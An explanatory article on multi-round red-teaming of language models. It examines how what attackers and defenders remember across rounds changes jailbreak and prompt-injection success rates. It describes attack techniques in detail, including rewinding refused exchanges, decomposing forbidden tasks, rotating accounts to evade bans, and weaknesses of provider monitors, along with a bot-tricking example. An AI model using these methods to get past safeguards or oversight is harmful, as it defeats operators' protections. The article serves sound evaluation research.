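# Attacker and defender memory in multi-round red-teaming of language models

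## What each side can remember in a red-team test

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities. An attack on a language model (a program that replies to text with text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) usually consists of messages. The attacker may be a person or a second language model. The tester counts how often the replies break a rule set by the model's developer or operator.

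Real attackers seldom give up after one refusal, so many tests allow several attempts. The tester must then decide what carries over from one attempt to the next. In a common arrangement, the attacker studies each failure and adjusts, while the target model starts every attempt with no record of the others. Other arrangements can give very different results for the same model.

### Basic terms

NIST uses "jailbreak" only for attacks in which a model's user tries to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications put the designer's instructions (the system prompt) in the same block of text as outside material, which may contain its own instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the injected instructions. In an indirect one, a third party plants them in something the application will read,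 such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of whole contests, in which the attacker reaches its stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates count goals rather than attempts, so a request that fails 391 times and works once can count as a full success.

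A judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a person, a text-matching program or another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompt and reply. Agreement with the majority vote ranged from 66% to 88%, and the worst judge missed 74% of the successful attacks. In a test with several attempts, a wrong verdict can affect the rest of the test by ending it early or giving the attacker misleading feedback.

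A turn is one message to the model and its reply. A session is one conversation, and a new session contains nothing from earlier ones. A round is one attempt by the attacker, which may continue a session or open a new one. A battle is a bounded series of rounds between one attacker and one defender on one task. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), for instance, allowed up to 15 rounds per battle and stopped at the first success. It uses ASR@15 for the share of battles the attacker won within those rounds. Other papers use the same notation for the share of tasks on which at least one of several independent runs succeeds, so readers can't tell from the symbol alone whether anything carried over between tries.

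### Why a chat model has no memory of its own

A language model uses the text in its input to compute the probability of each possible continuation, then samples its reply according to those probabilities. Chao and colleagues write this as R ~ q(P), where P is the prompt, R the reply and q the model. The model's parameters do not change when a conversation ends, and the next reply depends only on the text in the next input.

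Chat products appear to remember because the software around the model sends the earlier text again. *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. That program may also write the earlier replies itself, so a model's input can contain answers the model never gave. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side until five minutes after its last request.

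When people say that a model remembers something, either somebody sent the earlier text again or some other component stored it. Whoever assembles the input also decides what to leave out. An attacker who assembles it can delete a refused exchange while keeping a private note of it, which is called rewinding. The attacker in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this.

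### Where memory can sit

The attacker's notes are the simplest form of memory. They can hold old prompts, the replies, the judge's scores and guesses about why an attempt failed, and the defender cannot erase the notes.

The defender's most obvious memory is the conversation the model reads. If the third round continues the first round's session, the model's input includes the first request and the refusal. Some agents (models that act through tools such as a file system) also write notes to a file that later sessions load. These notes can also help the attacker. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent encounters planted text in one session, does ordinary work in the next, and then encounters the same text again. The test measures whether the attack succeeds and whether the planted instruction persists.

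A monitor is a separate program that reads the traffic and can raise an alarm or block a request. It may follow one conversation from start to finish and add up small signs of trouble that would not stand out in any single message. An account-level record is a provider's log of one user's requests across separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links requests from many accounts.

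The defence itself can also change between rounds. NIST lists banning the user and repairing the weakness among the responses to an attack that shows up in the logs. A repair stays in place even if every session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it, and the attacker's wins fell from 110 to 70 of 270 battles. The attacker stopped winning on two of the six tasks, but the paragraph made no difference on a third, which involved a secret left over from another user's session. They compared two versions of the instructions and did not switch in the middle of a battle, but an operator who reads the logs could make the same change between rounds.

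### The two-by-two grid

Test designs differ mainly in whether the attacker keeps its history and whether the defender keeps the earlier rounds, which gives four set-ups. To see how they differ, suppose a shop runs a support bot that may give a discount code only to customers whose parcel arrived late. The attacker has no late parcel and gets three rounds. The judge is a program that searches the bot's replies for the code.

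An attacker that keeps notes may face a bot that begins each round in a new chat. In round one, the attacker asks for the code, and the bot declines, explaining that the code is for late parcels. In round two, the attacker reports a late parcel, and the bot asks for an eight-digit order number. In round three, the attacker opens with the late parcel and an invented eight-digit number. The bot's input now contains a polite customer's complete story and no sign of the two earlier rounds that shaped it. Unless the bot can look the number up, it has little reason to refuse.

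If the same attacker sends the same three messages in a single chat, the bot's input by round three also contains the bare request for the code, a late parcel mentioned only after the bot had explained the rule, and an order number given only after the bot had asked for one. A careful human clerk would be suspicious of this pattern. Testers have to check whether the bot's reply reflects it, since a long and friendly exchange can also make the last request look routine.

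If neither side remembers anything between rounds, the attacker opens three new chats and asks for the code from scratch each time, without using what the bot revealed about parcels. It can still succeed by luck. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% chance per try becomes about 14% over three rounds. Over many tries, this effect can outweigh everything else. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, after increasing the randomness of its replies. They used no attack technique, and the attacker learned nothing between tries. Within 50 tries, 83% of the requests had produced at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. The researchers say many of the requests were not really harmful, which inflates the figure.

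In the remaining set-up, the attacker forgets earlier attempts but the bot keeps the whole chat. The attacker asks for the code three times in one conversation, and by the third request the bot's input includes the first two requests and both refusals. Few real attackers would work like this, but a tester can create this set-up without noticing by feeding a list of saved prompts into one open session.

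The best-known automated attacks fall into different parts of the grid. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model uses its earlier prompts, the replies and the judge's scores to write each new prompt, while the target answers each prompt "without context or history". A standard run consists of 30 parallel streams of at most three prompts each, so no prompt draws on more than two failures. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, whose attacker writes several variations at each step while an evaluator model discards the weak ones. Limiting the attacker to one variation per step cut its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, so memory is evidently only part of what makes such an attacker strong.

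Crescendo, an attack described by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, takes place within a single continuous conversation and adapts each message to the model's earlier replies. The attacker depends on the defender's memory, so *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming methods, rates models that keep no conversation history as more resistant to it. However, in most of their manual attempts, Russinovich and colleagues edited and resubmitted a question that the model had refused, or restarted the chat where the interface did not allow editing, so the model's input did not always include the refusals.

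| | Defender loses earlier rounds (fresh session) | Defender keeps earlier rounds (persistent session) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker keeps history** | PAIR and TAP; the shop attacker with notes and new chats | Crescendo; the shop attacker in one long chat |
| **Attacker loses history** | The same request again in separate chats | Saved prompts, one after another, in one chat |

### What a success rate means without the cell

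The same model can look robust in one cell of this grid and weak in another, so a success rate means little unless the tester says which cell it came from. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that jailbreak success depends on the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do), the number of attempts, the judge and the defence in place. They want testers to specify threat models for repeated attempts in advance, and that specification should include what each side retains. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define a threat model as a success criterion, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, which include the attacker's resources and information. What each side retains is one of those conditions. If two tests differ in their conditions, their success rates estimate different quantities, and a larger sample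 will not make them comparable.

Jain and colleagues provide direct evidence that the differences can be large. They set three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors) against one another in 945 battles, with an attacker that kept its history and a defender that started every round fresh. The attackers won 108 battles within fifteen rounds but only 3 in the first round, so the first-round figure alone would make the defenders look nearly perfect.

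That comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory, because more rounds bring more chances as well as more to learn from. Two smaller controls come closer to isolating it. In the first, which covered three tasks and allowed up to 15 attempts per battle in both conditions, attackers with their history won 13 of 36 battles and attackers without it won none of 36. The second kept the attacker's instructions the same and varied the defender's memory. The attacker won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that started fresh and 17 of 54 against one that kept the earlier rounds. Both controls cover only a few selected tasks, and either gap could well differ in size elsewhere.

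The numbers in the grid should not be read as results of one experiment, because the two controls used partly different tasks and a different mix of models. Both controls tested an attacker with history against a fresh-session defender, and the attacker won 36% of battles in one and 57% in the other. Neither control paired an attacker without history with a defender that kept the earlier rounds, so that cell is empty.

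## Working out what attacker and defender remember in the deployed system

A test should use the cell of the grid that matches the system it is meant to represent. Knowing the model is not enough to choose the cell, because the same model can answer programmers directly, run a consumer chat service and power a shop's support bot, and an attacker can do different things after a refusal in each.

To work out the memory rules, a tester needs to know who assembles the text the model reads, what the attacker gets back after a failure, what the provider (the company that runs the model) stores, and whether anyone acts on those records during the attack. The attacker's own notes need less investigation, because a realistic test nearly always lets the attacker keep whatever it has seen. The bottom row of the grid is therefore useful mainly as an experimental control.

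### An API whose client supplies the conversation

An attacker with its own key to a model's API can write a program that sends the model requests. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic describes requests to Claude in much the same way. The attacker therefore decides which earlier rounds the model receives.

This attacker also learns a good deal from a failed attempt. It gets the full reply, and when Claude refuses, Anthropic's API returns a field naming the policy category that triggered the refusal. A tester who gives the attacker model only the text of the refusal withholds the category, which a real API customer would have.

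OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers. A developer can continue it by passing the identifier of the previous response, or by using a conversation object that lasts across sessions and devices. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, although developers can switch this off, and conversation objects have no 30-day limit. The developer chooses which stored response to continue from, so an attacker can presumably pick the last one before a refusal. The failed attempt and the refusal are then left out of the model's input, even though OpenAI still has them in storage.

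In this deployment the attacker keeps its history and also chooses the defender's column in the grid, so the test should give it the same choice. An attacker with that choice does at least as well as it would under the better of the two fixed rules, provided it knows which rule is better for the task. Attempts it deletes should still count toward its query limit. Novikova and colleagues capped every method at 20 queries per run and counted the exchanges that their attacker erased.

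If the attacker is instead a customer of a shop that uses the API, the shop's server assembles the message list and the customer can only type into the chat window. The session persists as long as the window stays open. Closing it may give the customer a clean start, but that depends on how the shop wrote its software, so the tester has to ask the shop.

### Consumer chat services

The official ChatGPT and Claude apps store conversations, like the systems in the persistent-session column, but their users can return to an earlier point in a few clicks. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT explains how to edit any of one's own messages, retry any reply, or branch from an earlier point into a new chat.

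Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation as a last resort in rare cases of persistent abuse. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the user can still open a new chat immediately, so the next session can start clean. The user can also edit earlier messages to create new branches of the ended conversation, which Anthropic allowed so that people would not lose long-running chats.

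An ordinary user can rewind the conversation by editing an earlier message, as an API client can by leaving messages out. Unlike an API client, the user can't write the model's replies.

A new chat can also draw on earlier ones. If a user has turned on the setting, ChatGPT can use relevant information from past conversations, according to OpenAI's help pages on memory. Since July 2026, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations, according to Anthropic's release notes. A refused request might leave a record in memory and make the model more cautious next time. Memory might also help the attacker, if it got a useful falsehood about itself stored there. Neither company's description shows which is more likely.

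An attacker who doesn't want to risk being remembered can use a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats create no memories, and the user can choose an unpersonalised one before starting. Testers who use an ordinary account should record the memory setting, because leaving memory on can unintentionally carry information from one round into the next. It is probably most useful to test both with memory off, which a determined attacker would choose, and with memory on, which most accounts presumably have.

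The company stores chats under different rules from those that govern the model's input. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI keeps regular chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. It may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When an attacker deletes a failed attempt, it disappears from the screen at once, but OpenAI may keep it for weeks.

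These product rules change, sometimes suddenly. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people complained that an update a few hours earlier had limited them to editing their last message. A tester who relied on editing earlier messages would no longer have been simulating the deployed product, so test reports should include the date of the test.

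### Documents written by somebody else

An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection often gets little feedback. Suppose the shop uses an agent to prepare payments, and a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice. The agent reports to the shopkeeper, so the supplier learns only whether the money arrives. Someone who plants text on a public web page for strangers' agents to find may learn nothing. But an agent that answers email automatically could send its whole reply to the attacker.

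Many multi-round tests give the attacker full feedback because they grew out of work on direct attacks. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe a threat model in which the attacker sends a prompt, gets a response and uses it to write the next prompt. They regard the threat model as compatible with indirect attacks but study only direct ones for simplicity.

Indirect attacks make up 11 of Jain and colleagues' 21 scenarios, and the attacker saw the defender's replies and the judge's feedback in all of them. In one scenario, an author replies to a paper's reviewers and hides a forged update to their scores in the reply. A real author would probably submit one such reply and later hear whether the paper was accepted. The benchmark's attacker could read the model's answer and try again up to fourteen times. For scenarios like this one, the published success rate is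 therefore for an attacker with much more information than a real one would normally have.

To make up for the missing feedback, the attacker can buy the same product or build a copy of it, refine the text there with full feedback, and plant only the version that worked. An experiment by Jain and colleagues gives some idea of how well this could work. They replayed each input sequence from 62 winning battles three times against each of their three models, always in fresh sessions. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model that had originally lost the battle, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two models. Transfer between models varied greatly by direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

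Attackers won about 11% of the original battles. If these rates held in the field, an attacker who rehearsed on the right model and then delivered the texts blind would win roughly 8% of the time, and one who rehearsed on the wrong model about 1%. These are rough calculations that probably overestimate the attacker's chances. The replays used the same task instructions as the original battles, which an outsider would have to guess, and each replay could send several inputs, while a real attacker might be able to plant only one. The figures also pool direct and indirect scenarios. Still, they suggest that an attacker without live feedback is dangerous if it knows which model it faces.

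Each planted document usually reaches the defending model in one of the victim's sessions, alongside the victim's real task. If the agent reads a whole inbox, the first two attempts may still be there alongside the third. If it keeps notes between sessions, those notes may contain an earlier attempt.

The operator may also learn more than the attacker. OpenAI's API can send a safety alert to the developer's project about a potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive action. The alert goes to the agent's operator, not to the person who wrote the document. The defender then learns from a failed attack while the attacker doesn't, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

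The most informative test of such an agent would run the same scenarios with no feedback, with only a yes or no, and with the full reply. A tester who can run only one of these should choose the one closest to what the author of the document would really see, and should allow rehearsal on a separate copy.

### Services that log by account and ban

A provider's log does not change the model's input, but if a person or program reads the log and acts on it, the attacker may get no further rounds.

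According to its developer page on safety checks, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Developers can also attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for one end user. OpenAI may delay replies to that user while it runs more checks. After a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier, and it says it cannot currently lift such a block.

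A tester should not rely heavily on this. OpenAI says it currently applies these restrictions to identifiers with risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so someone trying to get the shop's discount code would not trigger them. The shop would need its own log. Seven days is also a long time, since an automated attacker could finish fifteen rounds in minutes. OpenAI might block one identifier sooner, but it doesn't say how soon.

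The warnings are feedback, because they show the attacker that somebody has noticed. They include errors, emails and the safety message that OpenAI asks users to quote when they contest a block. The attacker in a test should receive these signals too.

Bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of winning. Suppose the attacker succeeds in each round with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b before the next round. The chance that a round ends with neither a win nor a ban is q = (1 − p)(1 − b), and the attacker's chance of winning within k rounds is p(1 − q^k)/(1 − q). With p at 5% and no bans, the attacker has a 54% chance of winning within fifteen rounds. A 10% risk of a ban after each failure lowers this to 31%, and a 50% risk lowers it to just under 10%. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between rounds. An attacker that does learn has better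 chances in later rounds, which a ban would keep it from reaching.

Any test with a ban rule also needs to measure the share of ordinary users' sessions that finish without a block. Otherwise, a strict rule would look excellent even if it banned many honest customers. Pfister and colleagues measure this, and they model attackers and ordinary users separately.

How much a provider can see also depends on the customer's contract. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests, such as one that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. This is similar to what an attacker does in a multi-round test. However, eligible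 organisations can temporarily use Claude Fable 5.2 without retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November 2026. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. The new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September. For customers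 still on the older system, a fresh-session defender closely matches the whole service, except that warnings may still add up against the account.

### An attacker with several accounts

An attacker who expects a ban can spread the rounds over several accounts. The attacker keeps their notes across accounts, while each account starts with an empty record unless the provider links them. In the calculation above, a 50% risk of a ban after each failure reduced the attacker's chance of winning to just under 10%. Using five accounts with the same odds raises it back to 39%, again assuming the attacker learns nothing.

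OpenAI leaves part of this problem to the developers who build on its models, telling them to have controls that stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Its best-practice guide recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them, and it allows a session ID instead for people who haven't logged in. A block on a session ID presumably lasts only until the visitor gets a new one. Developers also choose which identifier to send, so it is only as reliable as their own check on who the user is.

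Providers do link accounts at least some of the time. Gizmodo describes an OpenAI report on an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, and on accounts linked to the Chinese government. These cases show that investigators can connect activity to a group, but not that anyone would connect two new accounts quickly enough to stop the second from succeeding. Some attackers also don't need to open an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and a stolen account can have a long history of legitimate use.

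Vetting users before their first request can make bans harder to evade. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, so a banned user can't simply sign up again, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available. A test of account rotation therefore has to fix the number of accounts and state what each would require in the real service, such as an email address, a payment card, an identity document or an approved contract. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) more simply assumes that the defender can follow a user under a stable account, but notes that attackers may rotate accounts.

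### Whether the fresh session is a fair default

Jain and colleagues justify their default by describing an adversary who opens a new session for every attempt and learns from the earlier ones. They are clearly right that this is technically possible, both for an API client and for a Claude user, even after Claude has ended the chat.

The fresh session was harder for the defender in the control experiment, but it is not necessarily the worst case for every defender, because an attack such as Crescendo depends on a continuing conversation. Real users can usually choose whether to start a new session, so an attacker will stay in the old chat whenever that works better.

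Anthropic makes the opposing case in its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. It argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that analyses each interaction separately and then discards the data will miss it. Experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give this argument some support. Their attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that look harmless individually, then uses a weaker model to combine the answers. GPT-5 yielded correct answers to about 1% of 50 harmful biology questions when asked directly, and to 45% when the attacker split them up. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing probably accounts for some of the correct answers. A test that resets the defence after every message can't show whether a monitor would have detected the pattern.

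This objection defeats the default only if the provider recognises the same person across sessions, keeps enough of the record, reviews it across sessions, and acts before the attacker succeeds. Optional identifiers and rotated accounts make it harder to recognise the person, and zero-retention contracts can prevent the provider from keeping the record. OpenAI's published blocks concern biology and chemistry, and its cut-off for organisations usually takes a week. Under Anthropic's new safeguards, flags go to the customer's own staff, so the speed of the response depends on them. The objection has almost no force for the shop's discount code unless the shop does its own monitoring. It is much stronger for someone seeking help with a pathogen through one account at a major provider.

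A fresh-session success rate is therefore best read as the model's failure rate without the provider's investigators. That rate is useful, and for many small deployments it may be close to the failure rate of the whole system. Jain and colleagues recommend reporting persistent-session results alongside it. Those results can't replace an account-level record, because putting the earlier rounds into the model's input tests whether the model detects a pattern, while a provider's log relies on a separate monitor that may have access to rounds the model never receives.

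Outsiders can't reconstruct the monitor from what the companies have published. On its safety checks page, OpenAI doesn't say how many high-risk requests count as repeated, and it warns that the criteria may change. Anthropic says its new safeguards will analyse a rolling window of traffic but doesn't give the window's length. Neither company's announcement explains how it decides that two accounts belong together or how often it flags innocent users. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published threshold would show attackers how far they could go. Testers can use the real rules if the operator cooperates. Otherwise, they should run the battles under several assumed ban rates and publish the whole range, since a single guess would look more precise than it is.

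The table gives a starting rule for each deployment. In every row the attacker keeps its own notes.

| Deployment | What the attacker sees after a failure | What the model sees next | What the provider stores | Rule for the test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, attacker holds the key | The full reply; with Claude, also the refusal category | Whatever the attacker sends | From nothing to 30 days or more, depending on model, settings and contract | Attacker chooses a fresh, persistent or rewound session; deleted tries count | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic; rewinding of server-held conversations is inference |
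| Consumer chat | The refusal, a safety message or an ended chat | The edited or new chat, plus any saved memory | Chats until deletion, then up to about 30 days (ChatGPT) | Attacker chooses as above but can't write the model's replies; run with memory off and on | Documents for editing, new chats and storage; the effect of memory on later refusals is unknown |
| Agent reading a third party's document | Nothing, an outcome or the full reply | The document within the victim's session, perhaps with earlier attempts | The operator's logs and possible safety alerts | Usually a fresh session; limit feedback to what the author would see; allow rehearsal on a copy | Mostly inference; the alerts rest on OpenAI's documents |
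| Service that logs and bans | The reply, then perhaps a warning, an error or a block | Only the current session | Requests or warnings by account | Fresh session plus a ban rule; count blocked honest users | Documents for the steps; inference for thresholds and speed |
| Attacker with several accounts | The same, separately for each account | Only the current session | Separate records that the provider may link | Fresh session, a fixed number of accounts, a ban rule and a stated chance of linking | Mostly inference; the companies describe linking only in general terms |

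## Reading single-turn, multi-turn and adaptive results side by side

A tester who has settled the memory rules for a deployment will want published results measured under similar rules, but those results are hard to compare. If one attack works 5% of the time and another 95%, the gap may come from longer conversations, more attempts, an attacker that learned from its failures, or a more lenient judge.

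*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where M is the model, q_t is the attacker's new message and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. The formula helps distinguish three changes: taking more turns in one conversation makes H longer, making more independent tries resamples the reply with q and H unchanged, and learning from earlier tries changes how the attacker chooses q.

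Each of these can happen without the others. A script of six saved messages takes several turns but doesn't learn from the replies, and PAIR uses the results of earlier attempts to improve a single-turn prompt. Many published attacks combine all three, so a single success rate can't show how much each contributed.

### Whether the turns themselves matter

The belief that conversations are more dangerous than single prompts comes in large part from a 2024 study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Professional red-teamers attacked defended models over several turns, and the study collected 537 conversations in which they succeeded. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, while automated single-turn attacks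 on strong defences had single-digit success rates. Against a defence called CYGNET, the red-teamers succeeded 70.4% of the time and the automated attacks 0%.

This was good evidence that the defences were weaker than earlier tests had suggested, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of extra turns, because the two kinds of attack differed in much more than the number of messages. The human attackers could read each reply before writing the next message, and they had considerable professional experience.

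Ha and colleagues tested whether the turns were necessary. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), drops the model's replies and puts all the user's messages into one prompt, in one of three fixed layouts. They sent the original conversations and the single prompts to four models. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success because that threshold best matched the verdicts of two human experts.

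| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline result, that single prompts beat the conversations by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column, which gives the single prompt three tries and the conversation one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case. With one try each, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The extra tries also helped the single prompts against Llama Guard 3, a model that filters harmful text. It let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the layout, but 71.0% if the attacker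 could pick the best layout every time.

Much of the effect therefore survives without the turns, and a model doesn't always have to be led towards a harmful answer one step at a time. But M2S only removes the turns from the delivery of the attack, after red-teamers have used a conversation to find it. A red-teamer who wrote a fourth message had already read three replies, and the single prompt contains whatever they learned, so the result doesn't show that the attackers could have done without the conversations.

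If only replies with the maximum harmfulness score count, the compressed single prompts did worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the rate of such replies fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, perhaps because one reply had to deal with every message at once. Tactics that build on a refusal the model has just given also seemed to need a real conversation. The test was a little unfair to the conversations, since people had written the later messages in response to other models' replies, and a live attacker would have adjusted them.

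*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares scripted conversations with single prompts written for the same harmful aims, allowing one try each. Its benchmark contains 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 aims. The conversations succeeded much more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

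That gap reflects several differences between the two sets of attacks. A different generator wrote the single prompts, and the conversations entered the benchmark only after succeeding often enough across several models and judges. Focusing on the categories with the lowest single-prompt scores exaggerates the gap further, because some of those scores were probably low by chance. The comparison shows that these scripts are effective attacks, but it can't isolate the effect of additional turns. M2S is better designed for that, as long as each format gets the same number of tries.

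Unlike those two experiments, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an attacker that could respond to the target, and both sides kept the whole dialogue. The attacker, a fine-tuned Llama model, saw the target's replies but never the judges' scores. It held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each pairing of five harmful goals with three target models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models served as judges, and at least two had to agree on a success.

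The attacker won three conversations in the first round and one in the second. Twelve conversations continued past the first round, and the attacker won only that one in about 100 further rounds. In Jain and colleagues' fresh-session battles, by contrast, nearly all the wins came after round one.

Fifteen conversations are too few to show that persistence doesn't help. If they are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate runs from about 11% to 52%. The attacker was also weak in long conversations, because its training examples all had a single turn. In earlier trials with a longer limit, it gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley instructed it not to do this in the main experiment, but it still refused three times to write an attack. The targets' replies moved towards firmer refusals in the later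 rounds, possibly because they detected the pattern or because the attacks got worse.

### What extra tries add

Song and colleagues also tested an attacker that resends the same script without learning anything between tries. They report the share of scripts that succeed at least once in one, five or ten tries. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. RedQueen is an older benchmark built from templates.

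| Benchmark | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 69.6% | 84.9% | 88.5% |
| RedQueen | 38.3% | 78.1% | 89.0% |

MultiBreak looks far more dangerous with one try, but the two are level with ten. If a paper reported only one of these columns, its readers' impression would depend heavily on which one it chose.

A reader can't work out the ten-try rate from the one-try rate either. Against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with GPT-4o mini judging, MultiBreak's scripts succeeded 26.6% of the time on the first try. If every script had that chance on every try, 79% would succeed within five tries and 95% within ten. The measured rates were 66.5% and 77.9%. Some scripts work nearly every time and others almost never, and repeating the ones that almost never work adds little. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds for one script with a fixed p, but using the average p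 overstates the success rate of a whole collection.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. The DeepSeek model's one-try rate was 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o mini. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the replies they considered harmless. The GPT-based judge missed most of the harmful replies, so it agreed with the reviewers only 13% of the time.

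A judge with a 60% false-alarm rate would almost certainly count at least one of ten harmless replies as a success if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge is likely to make the same mistake about similar replies. The 60% is also uncertain, because at most 13% of the sampled replies were harmless. Still, each extra try gives a lenient judge another chance to count a harmless reply as a success, which inflates a ten-try rate in a way that can't happen with one try.

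### Attacks that learn the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), the best-known case for adaptive testing, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Some of these add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some put a filter around the model, and some run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with saved prompts or generic automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

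Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated agent does office tasks and encounters planted text. Saved attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. For two defences that rely on extra instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with saved attacks to above 95% with the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant filter.

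The attackers kept their history in different ways. In the search attack, a language model received selected earlier attempts with their scores and written feedback, then proposed new ones. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Another attacker used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters according to its results. It revised each attack over five rounds and ran 32 sessions per sample. Training carried what it had learned into later sessions, so part of its memory was stored in its parameters and would not appear in any transcript.

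An attacker can adapt to a defence's replies, to its published design, or to both. Against MELON, one of the hidden checks, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence, using only feedback from its failures, and 95% of the time once it also knew how MELON worked.

The jump from near zero to above 90% can't be credited to learning alone, though, because the attacker also went from a fixed template to hundreds of tries. The paper doesn't report a search that made 800 tries without using feedback, which would have separated the two effects. One hint is the median number of queries the search needed to find its first success, which was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini behind MELON.

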